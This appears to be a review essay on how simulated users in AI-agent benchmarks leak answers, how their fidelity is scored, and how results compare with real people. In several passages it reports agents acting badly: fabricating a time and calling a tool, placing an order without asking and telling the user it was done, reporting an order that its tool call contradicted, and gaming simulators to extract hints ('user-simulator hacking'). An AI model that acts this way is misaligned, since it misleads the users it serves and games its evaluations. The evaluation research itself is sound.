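In one scenario, the agent has to calculate a length of time but has no tool for getting the current time. The minefield is a call to the tool that subtracts one time from another, because the agent would have to guess the current time to use it. GPT-4 made up a time, called the tool and scored 0.

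This rule benefits agents that do little, as the silent agent benefited in τ-bench. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 76.8 on tasks that are impossible with the available tools, while GPT-4o scored 42.0. Overall, Mistral 7B scored 29.8 and GPT-4o scored 73.0. Lu and colleagues call the weak models' high scores on the impossible tasks a side effect.

None of the listed milestones depends on what the simulated user said. So an agent gets full credit for finding the reminder even if the user leaked its text, and loses credit if it searches for a doctor's appointment that the user invented.

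### MultiVerse: a short list and a lazy user

In MultiVerse, Yang and colleagues give the simulated user a goal and a short list of details hidden from the agent, usually one. In one bakery task, Maria Pinto has added bread rolls and croissants to her Friday delivery. The agent can find the delivery time in her existing order, but only the user knows that she wants 6 rolls and 24 croissants. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked how many of each and recorded the right numbers. In another, under different software, it entered one of each without asking and texted Maria that her order was in.

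The delivery time is not on the user's list, so if the agent asks for it, the user should answer "I don't know" and the agent has to look it up. The user can't leak what the agent should work out with its tools, because the user doesn't have that information. The user in ToolSandbox, by contrast, has the text of the reminder and must not reveal it.

The prompt also limits premature disclosure by describing a passive, lazy user who answers only the exact question. If the agent asks who should receive a message, the user gives the name but not the email address. The user answers yes-or-no questions with only yes or no, and says nothing useful in response to "can you tell me more". This tests whether the agent asks follow-up questions, as two runs with Claude Opus 4.6 show. In the failed run, the agent asked about a scheduling conflict and accepted the first alternative. In the successful run,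 it asked again, learned that the appointment needed two hours, and found a date that worked.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get a hidden item without asking for it. If the agent says it is about to enter 12 croissants, the user may reply, "Actually, make it 24." The rules allow this correction only if the user has not already given the number, the agent has named a specific value, and the agent has not yet finished the action. Stating a guess is better than acting on it silently, but succeeding this way does not show that the agent noticed that information was missing.

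The rule on confirmations has a different weakness. It lets the simulated user approve any action that does not obviously conflict with its goal. If the agent asks whether to mark Maria's deposit as paid, the user may say yes without knowing whether it was paid. Another rule forbids the user to make up information, and the model playing the user has to decide which rule applies.

No restriction on the simulated user can prevent the agent from making a lucky guess from the files. In one task, the user has one of ten playlists in mind. All 45 attempts that succeeded without hearing from the user chose the same playlist, whose title sounded like house music.

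To check the simulated user, reviewers read 100 conversations in which it had replied at least once, and found that it broke no rules in 97. In the other three, the user corrected a message that the agent had already sent, left out a requirement about how to communicate, and approved a second message when its goal allowed only one. The true share of conversations without a broken rule is plausibly between 91.5% and 99%. The second reviewer could see the first one's verdict, so the two readings were not independent.

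The rate is high partly because the simulated user has so little to do. It measures fidelity to a narrow role that is often unlike a person's. When the agent asks "Can you help me with this?", the prompt suggests the answer "I don't wish to provide any information". When the agent reports that it has sent an email with a wrong detail, the user is supposed to say "Okay". A real person whose dinner invitation had gone out with the wrong time would object, and the agent would have to send a correction. MultiVerse mostly does not test that kind of recovery. Yang and colleagues accept this limitation and say that their scores do not cover the full range of how people work with agents.

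### A literature search that checks each reply

According to *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System*, telling a model not to disclose an answer in its context cannot prevent leaks, so designers have to leave the answer out. Its simulated user reads reviews of the target item in which the proper nouns have been replaced. *Multi-Turn Agentic Scientific Literature Search via Workflow Induction* (2026) instead shows the simulated user the correct answers and checks the user's messages.

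In this benchmark, a user starts from one scientific paper and wants related ones, such as later work that builds on it. Between 6 and 15 papers count as correct. The agent may ask up to four or five questions, each with three to five possible answers, before it searches and returns 50 papers. A large Qwen3.5 model plays the user and receives the details of the correct papers so that its answers fit them, for instance when the agent asks whether the user prefers recent work.

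The designers try to prevent leaks in four steps:

1. The prompt forbids the user to mention titles, authors or other identifying details.
2. A program searches each reply for parts of the correct papers' titles and authors' names.
3. A smaller model looks for less direct giveaways.
4. If either check flags the reply, the user writes a new one. If it keeps leaking, a generic statement of preference replaces its answer.

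The second step stops the leak that iEvaLM's ban on naming the film did not, because the program works even when the simulated user does not follow its instructions. It still misses descriptions, such as "the paper that introduced the transformer" for *Attention Is All You Need*. Only the smaller model could flag such a reply. The paper does not report how often either check was triggered or how many leaks got past them.

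The scores are indirect evidence that the simulated user did not often name the papers, since that would probably have produced larger and more consistent gains. With web search, GPT-5.4 placed at least one correct paper among its first five in 72.5% of cases without asking questions and in 79.0% when it asked them. A small Qwen3.5 model using the benchmark's search tools fell from 69.0% to 58.0% when it asked questions. However, these scores cannot separate the effect of honest preferences from that of hints. A run with a user who had only a description of the preferences, like the film viewer in SimpleUserSim, would help separate them.

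The multiple-choice format can also leak information. The simulated user sees the correct papers when it chooses an option, yet a reply such as "The second one" passes every check. A real researcher, who has not seen the papers, may choose an option that leads away from them. The generic replacement is also less natural than it sounds, because the most precise questions are probably the most likely to provoke a leak, so the agent would get a vague reply to a good question.

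In the same paper, six volunteers tried the systems. They were satisfied with 74.7% of the papers from PaperPilot, the paper's own system, and 32.0% of those from GPT-5.4. With the simulated user, GPT-5.4 with web search had scored 79.0%, slightly ahead of the trained version of PaperPilot at 77.0%. The two measures differ and six people is a very small sample, but the results with the simulated user did not predict how strongly the volunteers would prefer PaperPilot.

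### VitaBench 2.0: preferences the agent has to infer

*VitaBench 2.0* gives its 56 invented users more than 2,000 everyday preferences in total, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. The users order deliveries, visit local businesses and book travel. The agent isn't told their preferences and has to infer them from earlier conversations and from records of searches, orders and reviews, some of which are irrelevant or misleading. Preferences can also change from one task to the next.

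If the user fully answered "What do you like to eat?", the agent would not need the history. The designers' rule that the user must not make a task trivial therefore has to cover the preferences the agent is meant to infer. In MultiVerse, the same fact could be a hidden item that the user would be right to give when asked, so whether a reply is a leak depends on where the designer wants the agent to find the information.

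A simulated user that is not allowed to state a preference can still reveal it through its choices. If the agent offers a mild noodle soup and a spicy one, and the user picks the mild one, the agent has learned something useful for the current order without reading the history. The agent can also learn from a refusal. If the user gives a delivery address but will not discuss spicy food, the agent can tell that spice matters.

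This restriction probably makes the simulated user less natural than the others do. Someone with a stomach condition would normally mention it when asked about food, and an assistant that asks is being careful. Some tasks in VitaBench 2.0 also require the agent to get missing information from the user or the environment, because the right choice depends on circumstances that are not clear from the history. In those tasks, the user has to answer some questions and withhold the answers to others, and the agent cannot know in advance which questions the user will answer.

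The tasks are not trivial. With the whole history in its context and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 45.6% of attempts and solved 26.7% of tasks in all four attempts. That average could still include some tasks in which the simulated user revealed the solution.

### Finding the reminder in three yes-or-no questions

Suppose that the phone in the ToolSandbox scenario holds eight reminders: to buy the navy bathing dress, running shoes, milk and stamps, to call the dentist, to pay the rent, to water the plants and to book a haircut. The agent is supposed to check the time and work out which reminder comes next. Instead, it reads all eight and questions the user:

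| The agent asks | The user replies | Reminders that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Is it something you need to buy? | Yes | dress, shoes, milk, stamps |
| Is it something to wear? | Yes | dress, shoes |
| Is it for running? | No | dress |

The agent now knows which reminder to move, although the user never quoted a word of it. Each reply is true, as the prompt requires, and none looks like a leak on its own. Searching the replies for "navy" or "dress" would find nothing. A model checking for leaks could catch the problem only if it also read the agent's questions and considered all three exchanges together, since the first answer alone leaves four possible reminders.

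Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidates, so n answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ of them, or 1,024 with ten answers. With k options per question, the number is kⁿ. In the literature search, four questions with three options each allow 81 sequences of replies, and five questions with five options each allow 3,125. These are upper limits, because real questions seldom divide the candidates evenly. The agent also asks its questions before it searches, so it has no list of results to work through, although it may remember many papers from its training.

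Under MultiVerse's approach, the simulated user would not have the reminder's text and would answer "I don't know" to all three questions. It also could not recognise the right reminder when the agent read it out, so the designers would have to rely on the final-state check to verify that the agent had picked the right one.

Narrowing down the possibilities is sometimes the skill being tested. Lu and colleagues mention an earlier test, similar to twenty questions, in which the agent must choose good questions to identify something unknown and the user may say only yes or no. In the reminder scenario, however, narrowing down the possibilities lets the agent avoid the work the designers wanted to see. The score would not reflect this, because ToolSandbox counts turns separately from milestones.

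## UserProxyBench: scoring the simulated user itself

A benchmark score describes the agent, so a simulated user who says too much or gives up too early usually goes unnoticed until someone reads the conversation. UserProxyBench (Jain and Sandhu, September 2026) therefore gives the simulated user its own score. It pairs one agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with seven models playing the customer. The 375 tasks come from the telecom, retail, banking and airline domains of the τ-bench family.

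### Criteria from the customer's own instructions

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria for each task. It worked from the user instruction, the standing rules for customers, the list of the customer's tools and one sample conversation. It used the sample only to see what might come up, and relied on the instruction and the rules to decide what was correct. Each criterion had to quote the passage it came from, concern only the customer, and be something a conversation could clearly violate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations one criterion at a time, without being told which model had played the customer.

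The 2,141 criteria belong to four families: premature disclosure, fabrication, goal deviation and missed information. Fabrication includes cases where the customer claims to have done something it has not done. Goal deviation means the customer stops early, drops its goal or accepts an outcome that its instruction rules out. Missed information means the customer withholds facts the agent asked for or skips actions the agent requested.

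The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of conversations in which the customer met every criterion that applied:

UFS = conversations with no failed criterion / all scored conversations

A conversation fails if the simulated customer misses even one criterion. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a customer that met each one 97% of the time, independently, would score only about 0.84. The score also weights every fault equally, so a customer that mentions a phone number too soon fails just like one that abandons the task.

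### Seven customers for one agent

| Model playing the customer | Agent's mean reward | UFS | UFS in telecom | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.711 | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.474 | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.254 | $0.025 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.781 | $0.018 |
| Gemma 26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.588 | $0.015 |
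| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.737 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.325 | $0.014 |

The same agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, a difference of 15 points, depending on which model played the user. Without GPT-5.4 mini, the lowest mean is 0.720, which halves the range to 7.6 points. With one run per task, each mean has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so chance may explain a good part of the remaining range. In the shop, however, the agent passed 88.6% of the tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the customer and 58.8% with GPT-5.4 mini, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

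The agent's reward is a poor guide to how well the simulated customer followed its rules. In telecom, the agent passed 94.7% of the tasks with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, but Sonnet broke a rule in more than half of the conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in about a quarter. Across all domains, the customer broke a rule in 24.4% of successful conversations, and the paper's domain scores imply that it did so in about a third of failed ones. Discarding every failed conversation would therefore leave most of the breaches in the data.

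About two-thirds of the breaches in successful conversations came from telecom, the domain whose customers had made the fewest errors in τ²-bench's hand audit. In the other three domains, the rate was about 13%.

### John Smith gives his number first

Premature disclosure was the most common fault, with 480 failures. The standing rules for every customer include "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it." In one telecom task that the agent went on to pass, Qwen3.6-35B, playing the customer, opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."

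Finding out who was calling was part of the test, but the agent never had to do it, so the pass does not show whether it would have asked. It still had to work out what was wrong with the phone. A simulated customer who checked the phone unprompted and announced that airplane mode was on would undermine the test more. The criteria also cover this, as pre-empting the diagnosis, but Jain and Sandhu do not report how many of the 480 failures were of this kind.

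UserProxyBench measured each fault's effect on the agent by comparing pass rates in conversations with and without the fault, for each combination of customer model and domain. It left out combinations with fewer than five conversations of either kind. There were only 134 goal deviation failures, but the agent's pass rate was 51.5 points lower when they occurred. With premature disclosure, the pass rate was only 4.3 points lower on average. The median difference was 3.3 points in the other direction, so the agent did better with premature disclosure in at least half of the combinations.

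Among successful conversations, which all earned the agent the same reward, those with premature disclosure averaged 1.06 fewer tool calls by the agent and 0.26 fewer questions. This pattern held for all seven customer models.

The two kinds of fault have such different consequences that a single score can mislead someone choosing a model to play the customer. When Jain and Sandhu left out the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. Gemma, for example, told the agent that a picture message had gone through ("Oh! It worked!") when the last check had failed. Qwen is therefore a poor choice for a developer who mainly wants to know whether agents ask questions, and Gemma 26B for one who needs truthful reports about the phone.

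### Did disclosure cause the missing tool calls?

Jain and Sandhu write that premature disclosure "causes" the agent to make fewer tool calls. Their comparison cannot establish that, because the conversations with and without the fault involve different tasks. A customer with a short instruction may be more likely to disclose everything at once, and a task with a short instruction probably needs fewer tool calls. The John Smith example adds to the doubt, because his phone number saves the agent a question, but the agent still has to look up the account.

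The 51.5 points for goal deviation have a similar weakness, since a customer may give up because the agent is already failing. In this case, at least, it is clear how deviation can cause failure, because a customer who accepts the wrong flight leaves the wrong flight in the database.

All seven models played the same tasks, so it would have been fairer to compare conversations with and without early disclosure on the same task. An even better test would have one model play each customer twice, with an instruction to disclose early in one of the two conversations. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment with recorded sessions in which people had agents build web apps, games and other products. GPT-5.6 Terra replayed each user twice, once normally and once with the requirements moved into the opening messages. Zhou and colleagues wanted to test methods of scoring simulated users, so they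 did not measure how much work early disclosure saved the agent, and they did not include the UFS.

Three of the four earlier scoring methods the paper tested detected the change across large groups of conversations. For individual pairs, no method, including the paper's own, rated the normal replay higher more than 58% of the time. These methods mostly measure whether the simulated user resembles a real one or keeps to its profile. The UFS's task is easier because an explicit rule requires the customer to wait.

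### Who checks the grader?

Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, so if it misreads an instruction, it may write a faulty criterion and then apply it consistently. The review by GPT-5.6 Sol protects against faulty criteria but not against faulty grading. The grader shows no obvious bias toward its own company's model, since Sonnet did poorly in telecom.

One of the two authors checked the work by hand, reading ten tasks from start to finish and another 50 criteria or verdicts. The check led to two changes in the procedure. But the seven models' conversations required up to 15,000 verdicts, and such a small check by one person cannot give a reliable error rate. Jain and Sandhu say the most important next step is a blinded study with several human raters.

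For telecom, UserProxyBench also uses a program instead of a judge to check whether the customer carried out the actions that the repair required. At least one action was missing in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those 54 the customer still passed every criterion. Some of these passes may be correct, because the agent may never have asked for the action. In 20 of the 54, though, the customer passed a criterion that dealt directly with the missing action. Counting the missing actions as breaches would lower the telecom scores by 1 to 7 points and leave the ranking unchanged.

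The single run per task matters most for the paper's advice to pick the cheapest model that reaches a required UFS. That model is Gemma 31B for a UFS of 0.84 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 3.2 times the price, for 0.86. Their scores differ by 1.9 points, but each has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a second run could easily reverse their order.

The same caution applies to the finding that customers with a higher UFS had longer conversations. The agent's average number of turns had a correlation of 0.955 with UFS and 0.594 with the agent's reward. With only seven models, the true correlation with reward could be anywhere from slightly negative to above 0.9.

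### Training agents with simulated users

A talkative simulated customer makes one test result misleading, but the effect could last when developers use simulated users to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts each task several times, and training makes the behaviour in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. *MUA-RL* (2025) added simulated users to this process for agents that use tools.

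Suppose John Smith gives his number at the start of every attempt. Agents then receive the full reward whether or not they would have asked for it, so training does not favour asking. Jain and Sandhu consider a training run with 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, where using Gemma 31B as the customer would cost about $1,100 per pass. At Gemma's UFS of 0.845, about 10,000 of the 64,000 conversations would contain a breach.

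They trained no agents, so the harm remains a prediction. Other experiments show that the choice of simulated user affects what an agent learns. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a customer whose wording hardly varied earned higher rewards, and sooner, than one trained with a more varied customer. But its performance got worse when other models played the customer. The paper calls this "user-simulator hacking", in which the agent learns phrases that draw extra hints from a particular simulator.

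In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small chat assistant, changing only the simulated user, and tested them with 283 people. People preferred the copy trained with an ordinary role-playing model as the simulated user over the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the copy whose simulated user had learned from real people's messages over the untrained assistant 58% of the time.

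*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage on a wider set of tasks. Its simulated user was trained on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits, such as withholding a requirement or not cooperating when asked to clarify. Agents trained with this user averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The agents trained with the *MIMESIS* user did better with all nine models that played the user in the test, none of which was used in training. No people took part in that comparison.

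Both experiments changed how closely the simulated user resembled a person, so neither isolates the effect of premature disclosure. They support the broader worry that an agent can score well with an obliging simulated user but learn little that helps it with other users.

Training agents with less informative users may not make them better at handling such users. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ²-bench's shop tasks by replacing sentences in the customer's messages with "[inaudible]". An agent trained with a clear customer passed 53.9% of the tasks when the customer was clear, but only 41.2% when about 40% of the customer's sentences were missing. An agent trained with the same share of sentences missing did no better when sentences were missing (39.2%) and worse with a clear customer (47.1%).

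Telling agents to ask more did not help either. On a separate set of booking tasks, a prompt saying that the customer's reply might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a garbled message but changed success by less than 2 points. The best results came from a method in which the agent wrote down, before each action, what it needed and what it still lacked, and training compared attempts that had reached the same point.

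Unlike customers who follow the τ-bench rules, who hold a fact back until the agent asks, these customers had already said the missing words and did not know that the agent had not heard them. The experiment shows that removing information at random is a poor way to teach an agent to ask, but it leaves open whether a customer who waits to be asked would teach it better.

### Difficult customers and impossible tasks

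A customer can also withhold so much that no agent could finish the task. To prevent this, Shim and colleagues had a language model check whether their uncooperative users had conveyed everything the task needed, and they reran any conversation where something was missing. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) needed a stricter check because its system, StressSim, searches for the customer most likely to make an agent fail.

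In StressSim, one call to a language model plans the customer's next move and another writes the message. For each task, a model rewrites the planner's instructions over several rounds, using up to 20 trial conversations, and keeps the versions that give the agent the most trouble. Without further limits, the search could settle on a customer who never says what they want.

UserProxyBench lists every fact the agent needs, and a conversation has full goal-information coverage only if the simulated customer states or confirms all of them. In the dinner booking for five people, a customer who dodges the first question about party size but answers the second has covered that fact. If the customer never gives the number, the conversation is invalid regardless of what the agent did.

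A valid conversation must also pass five checks on the customer's behaviour: it has to be natural, consistent, free of excessive repetition, open to progress and directed at the assigned goal. The search then maximises this score:

search score = −(share of subtasks the agent completed) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

A valid conversation in which the agent completes everything scores −1, while an invalid one scores at most −5, so making the task impossible doesn't help the search.

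Sharma and colleagues then collected five valid conversations per task and discarded the invalid ones. On 50 shop tasks, the results were:

| Agent | Customer | pass^1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ordinary | 58.8% | 78.8% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | adversarial | 38.4% | 66.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ordinary | 48.0% | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | adversarial | 33.2% | 63.2% | 11.2% |

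The agents still solved nearly two-thirds of the tasks at least once in four tries (pass@4), which is good evidence that most of the tasks remained possible. They seldom solved the same task in all four.

Each agent in the table faced customers tuned against that agent. When GPT-5.6 Sol faced customers tuned against Gemini instead, its pass^4 was 30.4%, about the same as with ordinary customers. The low figures in the table therefore show how far a search can lower a particular agent's score, and are weaker evidence of how the agent would handle the difficult people who happen to call. The search also did not always find the hardest customer. On MultiWOZ, one of Shim and colleagues' hand-designed users, who asks for services that do not exist, lowered Gemini's pass^4 to 16%, compared with 62% for StressSim.

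The most common tactic on τ-bench, present in 34% of the tuned instructions, was staged disclosure, in which the customer withholds a fact or a later request until a certain point in the conversation. John Smith, by contrast, reveals everything in his first message, which would still score full marks on a coverage check.

Two people checked StressSim's validity judge on 100 conversations. They agreed with it least on coverage. The reported rates imply that the judge flagged missing information in 13 conversations, and that one person agreed in 3 of them and the other in 8. The judge caught every case that either person identified. Being too strict is the safer mistake here, because it throws away some fair conversations but should let few impossible ones through.

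A gap remains because coverage does not depend on whether the user reveals a fact in time for the agent to use it. If a shop customer mentions a second item after the agent has used up the order's only exchange, the agent has all the information but can no longer complete the task. The failure is fair if the agent never asked whether there was anything else, as with Yusuf Rossi's thermostat. If the agent did ask and the customer said no, the customer made the task impossible, and only the consistency check could catch the false answer. About 8% of the tuned τ-bench instructions relied on an early action blocking a later one.

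The consistency check may be too lenient for that job. In a conversation that Sharma and colleagues present as a typical agent failure, the simulated user, Mei Davis, wants to exchange a broken blue office chair for the same model. Later she says "chef's knife ready" for no apparent reason, then chooses a black chair instead. The agent, GPT-5.4 nano, tells her that the black chair is on order, but its tool call exchanges the blue chair for another blue one. The agent misinformed her, but she had also contradicted her original request.

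## People in place of the simulated user: two studies on τ-bench

UserProxyBench measures how well a simulated user follows its instructions, but not whether an agent would do equally well with people. In 2026, two groups tested this by having people play τ-bench's customers.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in all 165 tasks, always with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest of them.

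In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shop tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Their agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 50.0% of the time with a simulated user and 45.2% with the American participants. But on the hardest tasks, which it had never solved with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. The first study suggests that simulated users make the tasks too easy, and the second suggests that they can also make them too hard.

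### Short replies and blunt corrections

Zhou and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant read a user instruction, chatted with the agent as the customer it described, and answered a survey. An LLM judge screened out conversations in which the participant had ignored the instruction or invented facts, which left 495, three per task. The screening probably raised the human success rate, because agents often fail when the customer strays from the instruction.

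In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name, zip code and order number, the participant playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and later thanked the agent for handling the return. The participant needed eight turns and GPT-4o three, partly because the agent at first failed to find the participant's account.

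| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| With a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach ("instead", "let's try") | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tend to give more information at once. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

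When the agent made a mistake, people were blunter than the simulated user. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the participant replied "No" and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and meanwhile told the agent to add three bags to another one.

Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviours by searching all the customer's messages for certain words and patterns, so "instead" counts as a change of approach even when the agent has done nothing wrong. The difference in politeness, at least, appears in both studies. Seshadri and colleagues found polite phrases in 39.2% of the simulated user's messages and 19.9% of people's.

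Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the agent in "easy mode". This is plausible, but the study does not show which behaviour makes the tasks easier, or whether the models' manner matters more than their closer reading of the instruction.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a model resembles people, Zhou and colleagues average six scores, each out of 100. Four compare behaviour: communication style, information given, clarification and reaction to errors. For each measured behaviour, with a rate M for the model and H for people, the score is:

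similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, for politeness and about 7 for its rate of very short messages. The fifth score measures how closely the model's survey answers about a conversation match the participant's.

The sixth score is based on calibration error, the difference between the agent's success with the simulated user and its success with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, using the agent's average success across all the simulated users, and calculate:

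calibration error = the sum over levels of (share of tasks at that level) × |success with the simulated user − success with people|

An error of 0.10 means the two success rates differ by 10 percentage points on average. The index uses 100 × (1 − calibration error). For the human row, the researchers compared the three groups of participants with each other.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Survey | Calibration error | Index |
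|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, 17 points below people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came near the bottom, yet its calibration error was as low as the error between two groups of people. Claude would therefore be a better simulated user than DeepSeek for a developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed. The index is more useful to someone who wants realistic conversations.

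The survey score for people, 97.4, looks too high. It implies that their answers differed by less than 3% of the scale, although different people had rated different conversations. When Dou and colleagues had pairs of people write with the same assistant on the same topic, 78.5% of the pairs gave it different ratings. The score may come from comparing group averages, which agree much more closely than individual answers. The survey accounts for about 4 points of the 17-point gap between DeepSeek and people.

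Prompting the simulated user to sound more human did not fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its rate of expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

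### Customers who disagree with the grader

People acting as customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored 0 to be successes, and 33% of those it scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. The τ-bench score was therefore almost unrelated to whether the customer thought the agent had succeeded.

This does not mean that the grader was wrong 70.6% of the time, because participants had neither the answer key nor the company's rules. Mei Kovacs chose the brighter lamp against her own instruction and would presumably have called her exchange a success. A customer may also not notice that a refund has gone to the wrong card.

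Some of the apparent disagreement in the other direction comes from the survey, which let people answer that the task had failed because of a policy that the agent had clearly explained. Of the conversations with that answer, 81% had a score of 1, which is the correct score if the agent was right to refuse.

The grader was probably wrong in some cases too, because the study used the original tasks, many of which have faulty answer keys. Someone who knows the rules would have to read the disputed conversations to find out how many the grader got wrong.

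### Eighteen tasks at six levels of difficulty

Before recruiting anyone, Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To choose tasks of varying difficulty for the human study, the researchers ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three from each of the six groups. About 340 people each did four tasks, two from the harder half and two from the easier half. The researchers had removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that participants would behave like themselves.

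With the American participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The largest differences were on tasks the agent had never solved with the simulated user, where it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks it had solved three times in five, where it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. In all four countries, the agent also did worse on the easiest tasks with young adults than with the simulated user.

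### How much is regression to the mean?

Some of this pattern would have appeared even if people and the simulated user had been equally easy to help. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will fail it five times in a row in about one case in six. The group with no successes therefore includes some tasks that the agent can sometimes solve, and the group with five successes includes some that it sometimes fails. On any new set of runs, with people or with the same simulated user, the agent will tend to do better on the first group and worse on the second, an effect called regression to the mean.

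The size of the regression to the mean depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they differ as much as they did for GPT-4o in τ-bench's original shop results, a task with no successes in five runs has a true success rate of about 9% on average. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally common, the average is 14%. Regression to the mean can therefore explain roughly a third to a half of the 30.8%. The rest probably reflects a real difference between the simulated user and people. A simulated user that misreads an instruction may misread it in every run, whereas some people will read it correctly.

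Regression to the mean explains almost none of the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because a group with three successes in five is already close to the middle. But each level contains only three tasks and 15 simulated runs, so its success rate can easily be off by 10 points, and occasionally by 20. By a rough calculation under the same two assumptions, the calibration error would be about 8 to 11 points even if the agent did exactly as well with people as with the simulated user on every task. The measured error of 15.1 points is higher, but it is much weaker evidence against the simulated user than it appears.

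The levels are unstable. In a second set of runs in the same study, the researchers told the simulated user to limit its politeness and ran the 18 tasks five more times each, and 11 of the tasks moved to a different level. They attribute this to the prompt, but under the assumptions above, 10 or 11 of the tasks would have moved without any change to it. For example, a task with a true success rate of 50% has only about a one in four chance of getting the same number of successes in two sets of five runs.

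This problem affects the difficulty levels in Zhou and colleagues' study less, because they average the results of 31 simulated users. In the other study, running the 18 tasks five more times with the original prompt and comparing people only with those new runs would have removed the regression effect.

### Dialect and age

Seshadri and colleagues divided the Americans into white participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent successfully completed 50.6% of the white participants' tasks and 39.4% of the Black participants' tasks. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

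| Age | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The gap was widest among the oldest participants, but only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or over, so the 33.4% is uncertain. Among 18- to 34-year-olds in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2% and did not differ significantly between countries.

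The cause of the dialect gap is unclear. The two groups wrote messages of about the same length (12.6 and 12.4 words) and were equally polite. The agent used the right tool with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for the other group. It may have misunderstood them, or they may have described the requests differently. Because the groups differed in both race and dialect, the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between them.

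The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. The error for Standard American English speakers is barely above what chance and regression would produce, but the error for AAVE speakers is well above it, mainly because the simulated user's average of 50.0% is more than 10 points too high for this group. A benchmark with a single kind of simulated customer would produce one success rate, which would not show the gap.

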